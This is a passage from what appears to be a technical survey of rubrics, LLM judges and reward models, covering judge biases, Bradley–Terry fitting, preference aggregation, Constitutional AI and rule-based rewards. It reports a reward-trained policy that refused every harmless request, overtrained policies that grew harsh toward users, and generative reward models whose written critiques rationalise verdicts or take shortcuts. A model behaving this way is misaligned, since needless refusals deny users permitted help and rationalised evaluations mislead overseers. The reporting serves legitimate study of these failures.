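Even one sentence in the prompt can state part of the standard that would otherwise be left to the judge. Lail added a one-sentence criterion to the general prompt for each type of question. The one for mathematics told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. These additions raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points at almost no cost. The model had presumably already learned that correctness matters more than creativity in mathematics, but the general prompt called for considering both.

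Judges can give very different scores even when they use the same rubric. *RubricEval* had three judges check the same answers from a small Qwen model against the same checklists. When they marked each whole checklist at once without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 scored the answers at 55% and GPT-4o at 80%. When they marked one criterion at a time and gave reasons, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. About half of the gap therefore came from the procedure, which a developer can change without changing the rubric or the judge.

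The remaining differences can be hard to correct. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, replaced HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1, with Gemma-4-31B. Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a particular conversation and stricter on the 34 general ones. No single adjustment could make the two judges' scores comparable, so the project compared models only when the same judge had scored them.

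How much a rubric limits the judge depends on its wording. The criterion about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate needs very little interpretation, but judges can interpret "Gives clear advice" so differently that changing the judge is almost the same as changing the standard.

### Agreement with people on single criteria

People also disagree when they apply the same rubric, so perfect agreement is an unrealistic target for a judge. HealthBench includes 29,511 judgements in which two to five physicians each decided whether an answer met a criterion. The usual measure of agreement here is macro F1, which balances false alarms against misses, weights "met" and "not met" equally, and equals 1 when two sets of verdicts match completely. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians' verdicts, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

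*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, reports less favourable results. On 52 of the original English cases, agreement between its judges and physicians scored between 0.667 and 0.674, compared with 0.728 among physicians. The sample is small and the judges are different, so the results don't really conflict. Together they suggest that good judges agree with physicians about as much as physicians agree with each other, or slightly less.

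Matching the typical physician is a fairly low standard, because physicians disagree with each other. For the Japanese version, two physicians checked 911 items and agreed with a macro F1 of 0.756 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.512, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers turned the two physicians' verdicts into scores for whole answers, the scores differed by 0.235 on average, out of a maximum of 1. A judge that matches the typical physician can therefore still score an answer very differently from a particular physician. The comparison also measures only how well a judge checks criteria, which a judge can do well without being good at medicine.

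Some disagreement between LLM judges and human graders comes from conventions that the rubric doesn't state. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark university chemistry answers against 27 yes/no criteria. It matched the human graders on 78.0% of verdicts, and on 80.7% when given five marked examples. In earlier work, RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, reached 86.8% after training on the graders' marks. Gemini is surely better at chemistry than RoBERTa, so the most likely explanation is that RoBERTa learned how these particular graders treated borderline answers.

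*RubricEval* tests judges on 3,486 verdicts about whether an answer followed one instruction, such as putting a list in date order. It reports balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. Judges' scores varied widely on the harder part of the benchmark.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on hard cases (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 |

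This table does not rank the models fairly. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had disagreed on the hard cases, so selecting these cases puts Claude at a disadvantage. OpenAI's o3 has an advantage because it and DeepSeek-R1 set the labels treated as correct for these cases. Two people checked 160 labels from the whole benchmark and agreed with 85% of them.

The benchmark also overstates how often judges fail on ordinary criteria, because it excludes every criterion on which the four models agreed. In a separate test against human labels, such unanimous verdicts were right 96.6% of the time. The benchmark does show that judges vary a great deal on disputed criteria. GPT-4o was right on only 61% of criteria about the order of items, some of which a short program could check.

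GPT-4.1's score on a sample of the benchmark also depended on the marking procedure. It scored 63.4% when it marked whole checklists without giving reasons and 82.2% when it marked one criterion at a time and gave reasons.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, from the American research institute RAND, seems to contradict this. RAND tested five language models on four sets of work that experts had graded. Giving the model a single rubric reduced the error in its grades by 9 to 25 percentage points, while splitting the task into separate criteria consistently did worse. But RAND measured the error in the overall grade, whereas *RubricEval* measured the accuracy of the verdict on each criterion. Correct verdicts can still add up to a poor grade if the criteria omit something the experts cared about, so a developer who needs only the grade should test both methods.

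### Position, length and self-preference

Judges are also influenced by details irrelevant to the standard. Jayarao and colleagues measured this by changing such a detail and counting how often the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge kept its verdict. They tested the judge both with reasoning, where it wrote out its thinking at length before deciding, and without it.

| Change | Same verdict without reasoning (%) | Same verdict with reasoning (%) |
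|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Make the worse answer longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Say that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Name a supposed author of an answer | 91.2 | 93.2 |

Length had the largest effect. On difficult chat questions, the judge's verdict stayed the same only 59.5% of the time without reasoning and 71.9% of the time with it. The judge is a small model, and larger ones may change their verdicts less often.

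A simple way to correct position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. If a judge always prefers the first answer, the average is a tie. This method doesn't correct length bias, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer picks the same answer in both orders.

Pointwise judging avoids the effects of answer order, but Chen and colleagues point out that the order of the criteria and the labels on the scale can also affect scores. They argue that such biases come from the prompt and remain when the judge changes. That claim is probably too strong, because answer order is also part of the prompt, and Qwen3 was much less sensitive to it when it reasoned.

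Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers written by itself or by a closely related model. Chen and colleagues trace it to the judge rather than the prompt, so rewriting the instructions is unlikely to remove it. The last row of the table is indirect evidence at best. In that test, the researchers added a sentence attributing an answer to Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert, so the result shows how the judge reacts to a label but not whether it favours its own style without one. Using a second judge from another developer is a sensible precaution. Whenever the judge and a tested model have the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports that model's rank under a different judge.

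### What a rubric adds to a judge that reasons

Jayarao and colleagues used RewardBench to compare judges that reason with judges given a rubric. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, and the last column gives the computation relative to the plain prompt.

| Method | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
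| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 7.2–9.0 |
| Reasoning first | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.5–2.5 |

Averaged over the four categories, the rubric added 4.9 points, the seven worked examples 4.5 and reasoning 10.5. The rubric needed about 1.3 times the computation of the plain prompt, while the worked examples needed more than eight times. Chen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that rubrics bring a marginal gain, but they mistakenly attribute the examples' computation to the rubric.

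The averages combine categories with opposite results. Reasoning was far better than the rubric on mathematics and code, where a judge can find errors by working through the answer. The rubric was better on safety, where the judge has to know the developer's policy and can't work it out by reasoning. The safety rubrics defined a proper refusal and also penalised refusing harmless requests.

The last column of the table measures computation, but reasoning raises the price even more. Companies usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, and a reasoning judge writes a lot. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) estimates that reasoning multiplies the computation for a decision by 2.3 to 4.4 and the price by 6.5 to 15.

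The extra money spent on reasoning is often wasted on easy questions. On 93.4% of ordinary chat questions, Jayarao and colleagues' judge was right both with and without reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared the two modes on three benchmarks, using other Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights. Reasoning helped substantially with mathematics and code, but on simpler judgements it helped little or reduced accuracy. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that explanations often hurt, although their judges wrote only brief explanations and were not trained to reason at length.

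The table compares a judge that has a rubric but doesn't reason with one that reasons but has no rubric, so it can't show what a rubric adds to a judge that already reasons. The savings question suggests that a good rubric can still help such a judge. The user gave no interest rate, and a judge can check the arithmetic perfectly without realising that the answer should have asked for the rate.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents, which search for evidence and write reports. Rubrics helped every judge find errors in the final reports, with the largest gain, 33.7 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rubrics had mixed effects on judging the steps leading up to a report, and some judges, especially weaker ones, did worse with them. Adding reasoning to a rubric helped mainly the stronger judges, and mainly on final reports, where the criteria covered the kinds of errors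 that appeared.

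## Scalar reward models: quality learned from comparisons

A scalar reward model learns to score answers from preference pairs, so unlike a judge, it needs no scoring instructions. Annotators are the people or models that label the pairs.

Researchers used this method in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, and later to improve text summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Annotators preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The whole procedure, from collecting comparisons to training a policy on the scores, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

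### From preference pairs to a score

The first step is to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs and is much quicker than judging each pair separately. But the pairs from one ranking overlap, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

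The second step is to change a language model so that it outputs a score. At each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, and its last layer turns these into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace that layer with one that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds the results to get a single number, the score. They take the score at the last token, when the model has processed the whole answer.

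The third step is to fit the scores to the comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has some positive strength, and that A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If r is the logarithm of an item's strength, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the network gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.82.

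The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the annotator's choice. Here, the loss is −ln(0.82) ≈ 0.2 if the annotator chose A and −ln(0.18) ≈ 1.7 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes/no outcomes, applied to differences in reward.

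Each pair pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other's, with a force equal to the probability that the network gave to the wrong outcome. If the network gave A a probability of 0.82, the force is 0.18 when the annotator chose A and 0.82 when the annotator chose B. If the two scores are equal, it is 0.5. The push is therefore larger when the network has the pair in the wrong order than when the scores are similar, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says it is largest when they are similar. A mislabelled pair can have a lot of influence, because its push in the wrong direction grows as the network improves.

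The label usually records which answer won but not by how much. Meta tried to use the size of the preference when it trained Llama 2. As Lambert explains, if annotators rated one answer 5 and the other 2, the loss could require the gap between their reward scores to be larger by a margin of 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as it scaled up.

### Why a reward is not a grade

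Adding 100 to both scores gives 102.0 and 100.5. The gap is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss stay the same. Every training pair compares answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to all the scores for one prompt and subtracting 50 from all the scores for another wouldn't change the loss either. The training data determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt.

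A score of 2.0 for a poem and 0.5 for some tax advice therefore doesn't show that the poem is the better answer. A developer who keeps only answers that score above 1.0 might keep every answer to one prompt and none to another for reasons unrelated to quality. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' answers averaged zero. This gives the scale a reference point, but an average over many prompts doesn't fix the level for any particular prompt.

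In practice, the same network scores every prompt, so each prompt's overall score level probably isn't arbitrary. But if the levels are wrong, the loss doesn't correct them. Comparing two policies by their average reward on the same prompts is safer, because any amount added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out. It also cancels out in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each score.

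In theory, the gap between two scores gives the probability that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring response, so a gap of 1.5 corresponds to 82%. Gaps from real reward models often can't be read this way. The two acceptable sentences about a forest differed by 25.1 points, which would mean that only one annotator in 80 billion would prefer the lower-scoring sentence. One reason for such gaps is that each pair often has only one label, so there is no conflicting label to penalize a wide gap. Once the network has the order right, widening the gap always reduces the loss, from 0.20 at a gap of 1.5 to 0.007 at a gap of 5.

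Lambert describes outcome reward models, whose scores are meaningful on their own because each is an estimated probability that an answer is correct. These models learn from individual answers labelled correct or incorrect rather than from pairs, so they need tasks with right answers.

### Where the standard comes from

A reward model's standard is whatever pattern the network learns from the labels and applies to new answers, and it is never stated. The annotators may well have had a written standard, though. Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rubric would show this priority as a weight that anyone could read, whereas the reward model was trained only on the contractors'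 choices.

Annotators judge the training answers, and the network later scores new ones. Errors can enter at both stages, because an annotator may choose the worse answer or the network may learn the wrong pattern from a correct choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators work under time pressure and may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

Reward models are often trained on labels from a language model, which makes them imitations of an LLM judge that take less compute to run. InternLM2-7B-Reward, one of the models tested in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), learned from more than 2.4 million pairs, some labelled by people and some produced with AI. Even if the judge follows a rubric when labelling the pairs, the reward model is trained only on its verdicts.

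The language model that developers start from also affects the standard, so two developers could use the same preference pairs and end up with different standards. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several language models and datasets. On mathematics, those built on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights beat those built on Llama models with 70 billion, apparently because Qwen was already good at mathematics. The dataset mattered too, with one better for teaching safety and another for factual accuracy.

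ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and a second network uses the prompt to set how much each rating contributes to the final score. Ordinary reward models return only the final score, so researchers need special methods to see what these models reward.

### What happens to disagreement

Fu and colleagues treat reward models, judges and rubrics as different approximations of one function that gives the quality of any answer by human standards. This makes sense if people disagree only because they make mistakes, but less sense if they want different things.

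People often disagree about which of two responses is better. The contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. These accuracies are better than they sound. If the contractors are interchangeable, then given how often they agreed, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a single contractor only 73% to 84% of the time. The figure would be 73% if contractors were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every pair were equally contentious.

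If annotators choose answer A over answer B in 60% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two reward scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The gap is the same whether every annotator is mildly unsure and chooses A 60% of the time, or 60% of annotators firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. A developer might want to treat these cases differently, because in the first it hardly matters which answer the policy gives, while in the second, giving A will disappoint the 40% who prefer B.

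Asking the same annotators the same question again would separate the two cases. Unsure annotators would repeat their earlier choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while firm ones would always repeat it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical work showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the mix of preferences under mild conditions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter result that requires annotators to rank at least three answers. The two results rest on different assumptions, but one comparison per annotator isn't enough in either.

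### Pooled preferences as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators differ in ways not captured in the network's input, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the average probability that an annotator prefers it to the alternatives.

In an invented example, a user asks for feedback on a poem, and the possible answers are a blunt critique, a balanced review and pure praise. Sixty percent of annotators rank them in that order. The other 40% put the balanced review first, praise second and the blunt critique last. The table shows the results if annotators compare every pair equally often.

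| Answer | Preferred to the other two, on average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt critique | 60% | 1.2 |
| Balanced review | 70% | 1.5 |
| Pure praise | 20% | 0.0 |

The balanced review gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the blunt critique to it. The fitted model predicts that only 42% would. More data wouldn't help, because no three scores can reproduce these preferences exactly. The best fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

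Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Everyone ranks the balanced review first or second, which is reasonable for a chatbot that serves millions of people. But Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that Borda counts favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The influence of irrelevant answers is harder to defend. Without the praise, the blunt critique would beat the balanced review by 60% to 40%. Adding the praise, which nobody ranks first, puts the balanced review ahead. A second, nearly identical piece of praise would raise the balanced review's average to 80% and leave the blunt critique's at 60%. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for reward models because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely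 resemble many others.

Data preparation can also change the winner. Many developers keep only the majority's label for each pair. Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat head-to-head. The blunt critique beats both of the others, so it would now come first. Annotators could also change the result by lying. If the 60% group falsely claimed to prefer praise to the balanced review, the balanced review's average would fall to 40% and the blunt critique would win.

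The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model gives information about it a low score, even though it would greatly help a few users and only slightly inconvenience the rest. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. But the Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if hidden differences only add the same kind of random noise to every answer.

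These results describe an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen score for every answer. In a real network, the scores all depend on the same weights, and Halpern and colleagues report that this can cause further errors. In a simplified model where the score is a linear function of fixed features, the fitted model can give the lower score to the answer in a pair that every annotator preferred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO doesn't avoid the aggregation problem, because it fits the same kind of differences.

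Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of mixing two standards in one dataset. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the dataset and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input didn't show which standard applied to a pair. The researchers then gave the model pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, with one safe answer and one harmful answer in each pair.

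| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Pooling the labels produced a compromise that scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. For the last row, the researchers trained a model to output a range of possible scores for each answer and used the low end of the range. An answer that is very helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it gets a low score. Using the low end was necessary, because the average of the same model's range did worse than the ordinary reward model, at 32.1%. Developers can train two models when they know which labels came from which instructions, but often they don't know.

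### Why developers use reward models

Despite these problems, people train policies on such scores, mainly because nobody has to say what makes an answer good. Halpern and colleagues argue that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it. For example, most people can tell which of two jokes is funnier, but few could write criteria that would reliably pick the funnier one. A reward model can in principle learn from such choices whatever the annotators couldn't explain.

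Reward models also take little compute to run, because they process an answer once and output a number without generating any text. Much of the cost comes earlier, when developers collect the comparisons.

Reward models need little compute, but they aren't necessarily less accurate than LLM judges. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* compares a Skywork reward model with 8 billion weights to o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, on the difficult questions in JudgeBench. The reward model was right 82% of the time and o3-mini-high 80.9%. The reward model can run on a single gaming graphics card and uses about one token per answer, while o3-mini-high used at least thousands. Newer judges are much stronger than o3-mini-high, so this is better evidence of the difference in compute than of which method is now best.

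### How accurate reward models are

Researchers usually test a reward model by checking whether it gives the better answer a higher score. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark, uses pairs of answers, so random guessing scores 50%. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six categories. Most of it uses sets of four answers, on which random guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original.

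The table shows percentage results for two reward models and two LLM judges. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is one of the reward models from the checklist study.

| Category | Skywork V2 (8B) | Skywork Gemma (27B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge | Claude Opus 4, as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 73.7 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 40.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 70.5 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
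| Safety | 96.7 | 94.2 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 93.2 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The newer Skywork model had the highest average of any model that Malik and colleagues list, although it is probably far smaller than the judges. Its lead over judges may have lasted into 2026, since Lail got 81.5% on the same benchmark by averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4. The comparison is rough because Lail left out the "Ties" category.

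Gemini was much better at mathematics, probably because it could work through a problem before giving a verdict. Precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", were hard for all the models, although a short program can check the letter "u" rule perfectly.

The "Ties" category tests reward models on questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than any gap among the right ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Annotators' choices between equally good answers therefore go into training as if one were better, and a policy trained on the resulting scores might learn to name the same colour every time.

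Most of *RewardBench 2* concerns errors that almost anyone would recognise. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to different preferences, using answers that are equally correct and differ only in style. The best of 24 models chose the right answer from a pair 69.97% of the time. When the models had to pick the best of several answers, the top accuracy was 49.27%. These results are disappointing because reward models are supposed to be good at capturing tacit preferences. The cause may be that training pools the judgements of many annotators, so models learn an average taste and have little training in adapting to unusual ones.

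High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a reward model relies on the right features. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists length as a known bias. Longer answers tend to contain more of what annotators want, so a network can learn to reward length itself. If the longer answer won 70% of the comparisons in a dataset, a network that measured only length would be 70% accurate, almost as good as the 72.4% for InstructGPT. Developers can subtract a penalty for length, but if it is too large, the reward model will undervalue answers that need to be long. Similarly, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that social bias doesn't reliably fall as scores on standard benchmarks rise.

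Accuracy is most informative when developers use a reward model to pick the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices. Accuracy is a much poorer guide to how well a policy will perform after training on the reward model's scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that this is partly because the policy's own answers may differ from those in the benchmark.

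## Systems that combine the three

Many systems use a rubric, an LLM judge and a reward model together, so no single label describes them well. Asking when the reward model uses the rubric is more useful.

Suppose a developer adds a criterion to a rubric requiring replies about head injuries to ask whether the patient takes blood thinners. If a judge reads the rubric every time it scores a reply, the next score will reflect the new criterion. But if the developer used the judge once to label preference pairs and then trained a reward model on those labels, the new criterion won't affect scores until the judge relabels the pairs and the developer retrains the reward model.

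The policy absorbs the standard in both cases, since training changes its weights. The distinction is about the scorer.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness. The written standard was a "constitution" of short principles. Under one principle, the better answer was the less harmful one, which a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

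The model first criticised and revised its own harmful answers using the principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. The trained model then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. A judge read the conversation, both answers and one randomly chosen principle out of 16, then chose between the answers. The researchers used the judge's probabilities as labels, so a label could be 70% for answer A rather than a plain win. They trained a scalar reward model on these labels and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then trained the policy on the reward model's scores.

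Probability labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly all close to 0% or 100%, much as GPT-4o's scores bunched together after it wrote an explanation, so the researchers limited those labels to between 40% and 60%.

The reward model's input did not include the principles, and 43% of its training comparisons came from people who judged helpfulness by their own standards, which aren't in the constitution. When the researchers trained policies for too long, some became too harsh towards users who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurances that the user was "valued". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but the new wording could affect the reward model only through new labels and more training.

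This is still easier to manage than human labelling, because a judge can relabel the pairs without human help. Bai and colleagues also point out that nobody can work out what behaviour tens of thousands of human labels collectively favour, whereas anyone can read a short list of principles. But reading the principles doesn't show what the reward model learned from them.

### Rule-based rewards

A reward model can learn something very different from the instructions behind its labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which annotators received detailed instructions on when and how a chatbot should refuse a request, and rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. The researchers added the resulting comparisons to a much larger set about helpfulness and trained a reward model on the combined data. The policy trained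 on its scores refused every harmless request in the test set.

The reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, although the instructions hadn't asked for this. It happened because only a third of the data for harmless requests included a refusal as a bad example, so refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The safety comparisons responsible made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers had to add more refusals as bad examples and train the model again.

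Their alternative, rule-based rewards, consults the standard during training. A judge checks each of the policy's answers against short propositions, such as "the response contains judgmental language", and gives the probability that each is true. The reward is

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ

where φ is usually the probability of one proposition and w is its weight. Some of the φ values combine several propositions into a class such as "ideal". The reward model in this formula learned only from comparisons of helpfulness. There are 18 to 23 φ values, depending on whether the right response is to comply, refuse firmly or decline with sympathy.

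People wrote the propositions and decided which combinations were better, but the weights came from fitting. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers of known quality. For a dangerous request, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a harmful answer. The researchers then fitted the weights to minimise

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer)

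In an invented example, the reward model gives a judgmental refusal 1.8 and a polite one 1.5. The judge puts the probability of judgmental language at 0.9 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Multiplying each probability by a weight of −2 and adding the result to the reward model's score gives totals of 0.0 and 1.4. The polite refusal's total is more than 1 higher, so the loss is zero and the pair stops affecting the weights. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the pair would keep pushing the scores apart.

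Fitting about twenty weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand to test and improve the judge's prompts. However, the method needs a capable judge. The largest one they tried judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly, while the smallest managed only 43.8%.

In a human evaluation, the policy trained with rule-based rewards was much more useful and slightly less safe than the one trained on the corrected human labels. It avoided needless refusals 97.0% of the time, compared with 84.7%, and unsafe content 97.3% of the time, compared with 100%. The evaluators were members of the research team, though they couldn't see which model had written each answer.

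### ArmoRM's named dimensions

ArmoRM is a reward model that predicts 19 ratings and then combines them, a little like a judge with an analytic rubric. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it on ratings of individual answers. If raters gave an answer 4 out of 5 for honesty, training reduced the squared difference between the model's prediction and 4. Unlike most preference labels, ratings also record how much better one answer is than another.

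A second network, trained on preference pairs, sets the weight of each rating based on the prompt. Safety can therefore count for a lot when a user asks about explosives and for very little when the question is about algebra.

ArmoRM's dimensions have names, but unlike a rubric, it uses no written definitions when scoring, so renaming "honesty" to "brevity" would not change any score. Some of the raters followed written rubrics, but the model was trained only on their ratings.

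A dimension's name can also be misleading about what it measures. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the dimensions correlated strongly with verbosity, so an answer could score higher on several apparently separate qualities just by being longer. To correct this, they subtracted part of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings, choosing the amount that brought its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. The correction may not hold for a policy whose answers differ from those in the dataset.

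Developers can see which dimension raised a score and change how much it counts, but they would need new ratings to change what a dimension such as "honesty" measures.

### Reward models that take the standard as input

A reward model can also learn to apply whatever standard it is given. *RewardAnything* (2025) introduces a generative reward model that takes a principle, a prompt and several answers, then writes its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking. It trains on rankings made under many principles, with the aim of following new ones. If this works, a developer who wants Mexican rather than European Spanish can edit the principle to change the ranking without retraining the model.

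*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does something similar with full rubrics. Several of the strongest available models apply a rubric to sample answers, and their median score on each criterion becomes the target. A smaller model is then rewarded for matching these targets and for producing machine-readable output. It learns to apply a rubric that is still supplied in the prompt.

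The separation is imperfect because the smaller model also learns how its teachers interpret vague criteria. Much of the standard for those criteria is therefore in its weights, even though it reads the text every time.

### Criteria that a model writes while judging

DeepSeek-GRM is a generative reward model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University. It reads a prompt and the answers, writes its own principles for judging them, uses those principles to critique the answers, and scores each from 1 to 10. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained it with GRPO on answers already labelled for quality. When the model compares several answers, it receives a reward of 1 if it gives the highest score to the one labelled best, and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether the principles are sensible.

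It judged more accurately when it wrote principles. Its average accuracy on four sets of benchmarks was 69.9% with them and 67.5% without. But in an earlier test with GPT-4o, self-written principles barely changed accuracy on difficult chat questions, which went from 76.1% to 75.9%. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores. That figure overstates the benefit, because they needed the right answers to choose the principles.

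DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same answers many times, writing new principles each time, and add up the scores. With 32 attempts, average accuracy rose from 67.9% to 71.0%. It reached 72.8% when a scalar reward model, trained to predict which judgements were correct, kept only the half it rated highest. However, each attempt may apply a different standard to the same answer.

HealthBench's criteria express what physicians require of a medical answer, whereas DeepSeek-GRM's principles are not requirements that anyone set. The principles may explain a verdict, but the explanation may be wrong. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that when training rewards only the final verdict, a model can reach the right one through weak or unsupported judgements, which makes its written evaluation a rationalisation. DeepSeek's work hinted at this problem. To get more training examples,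 the researchers sometimes told the model in advance which answer was best, and it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique.

The proposed remedy, STEP-GRM, also trains the model on how it builds the rubric and on its verdicts for individual criteria. This made those verdicts more accurate and produced better policies. It should also make the written evaluation a better guide to the answer's quality, but the criteria would still be the model's own rather than requirements set by a person.

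The same is true when a model writes criteria from a human point of view. Fu and colleagues had a model write criteria in each of five roles, including a user, an expert and an educator. One prompt asked for an analysis of every company listed on the NASDAQ. An ordinary generated rubric rewarded responses that listed all the companies, while the rubric from the five roles rewarded responses that said this was impractical. The second rubric is better, but its "user" criteria are a model's guess at what users want.

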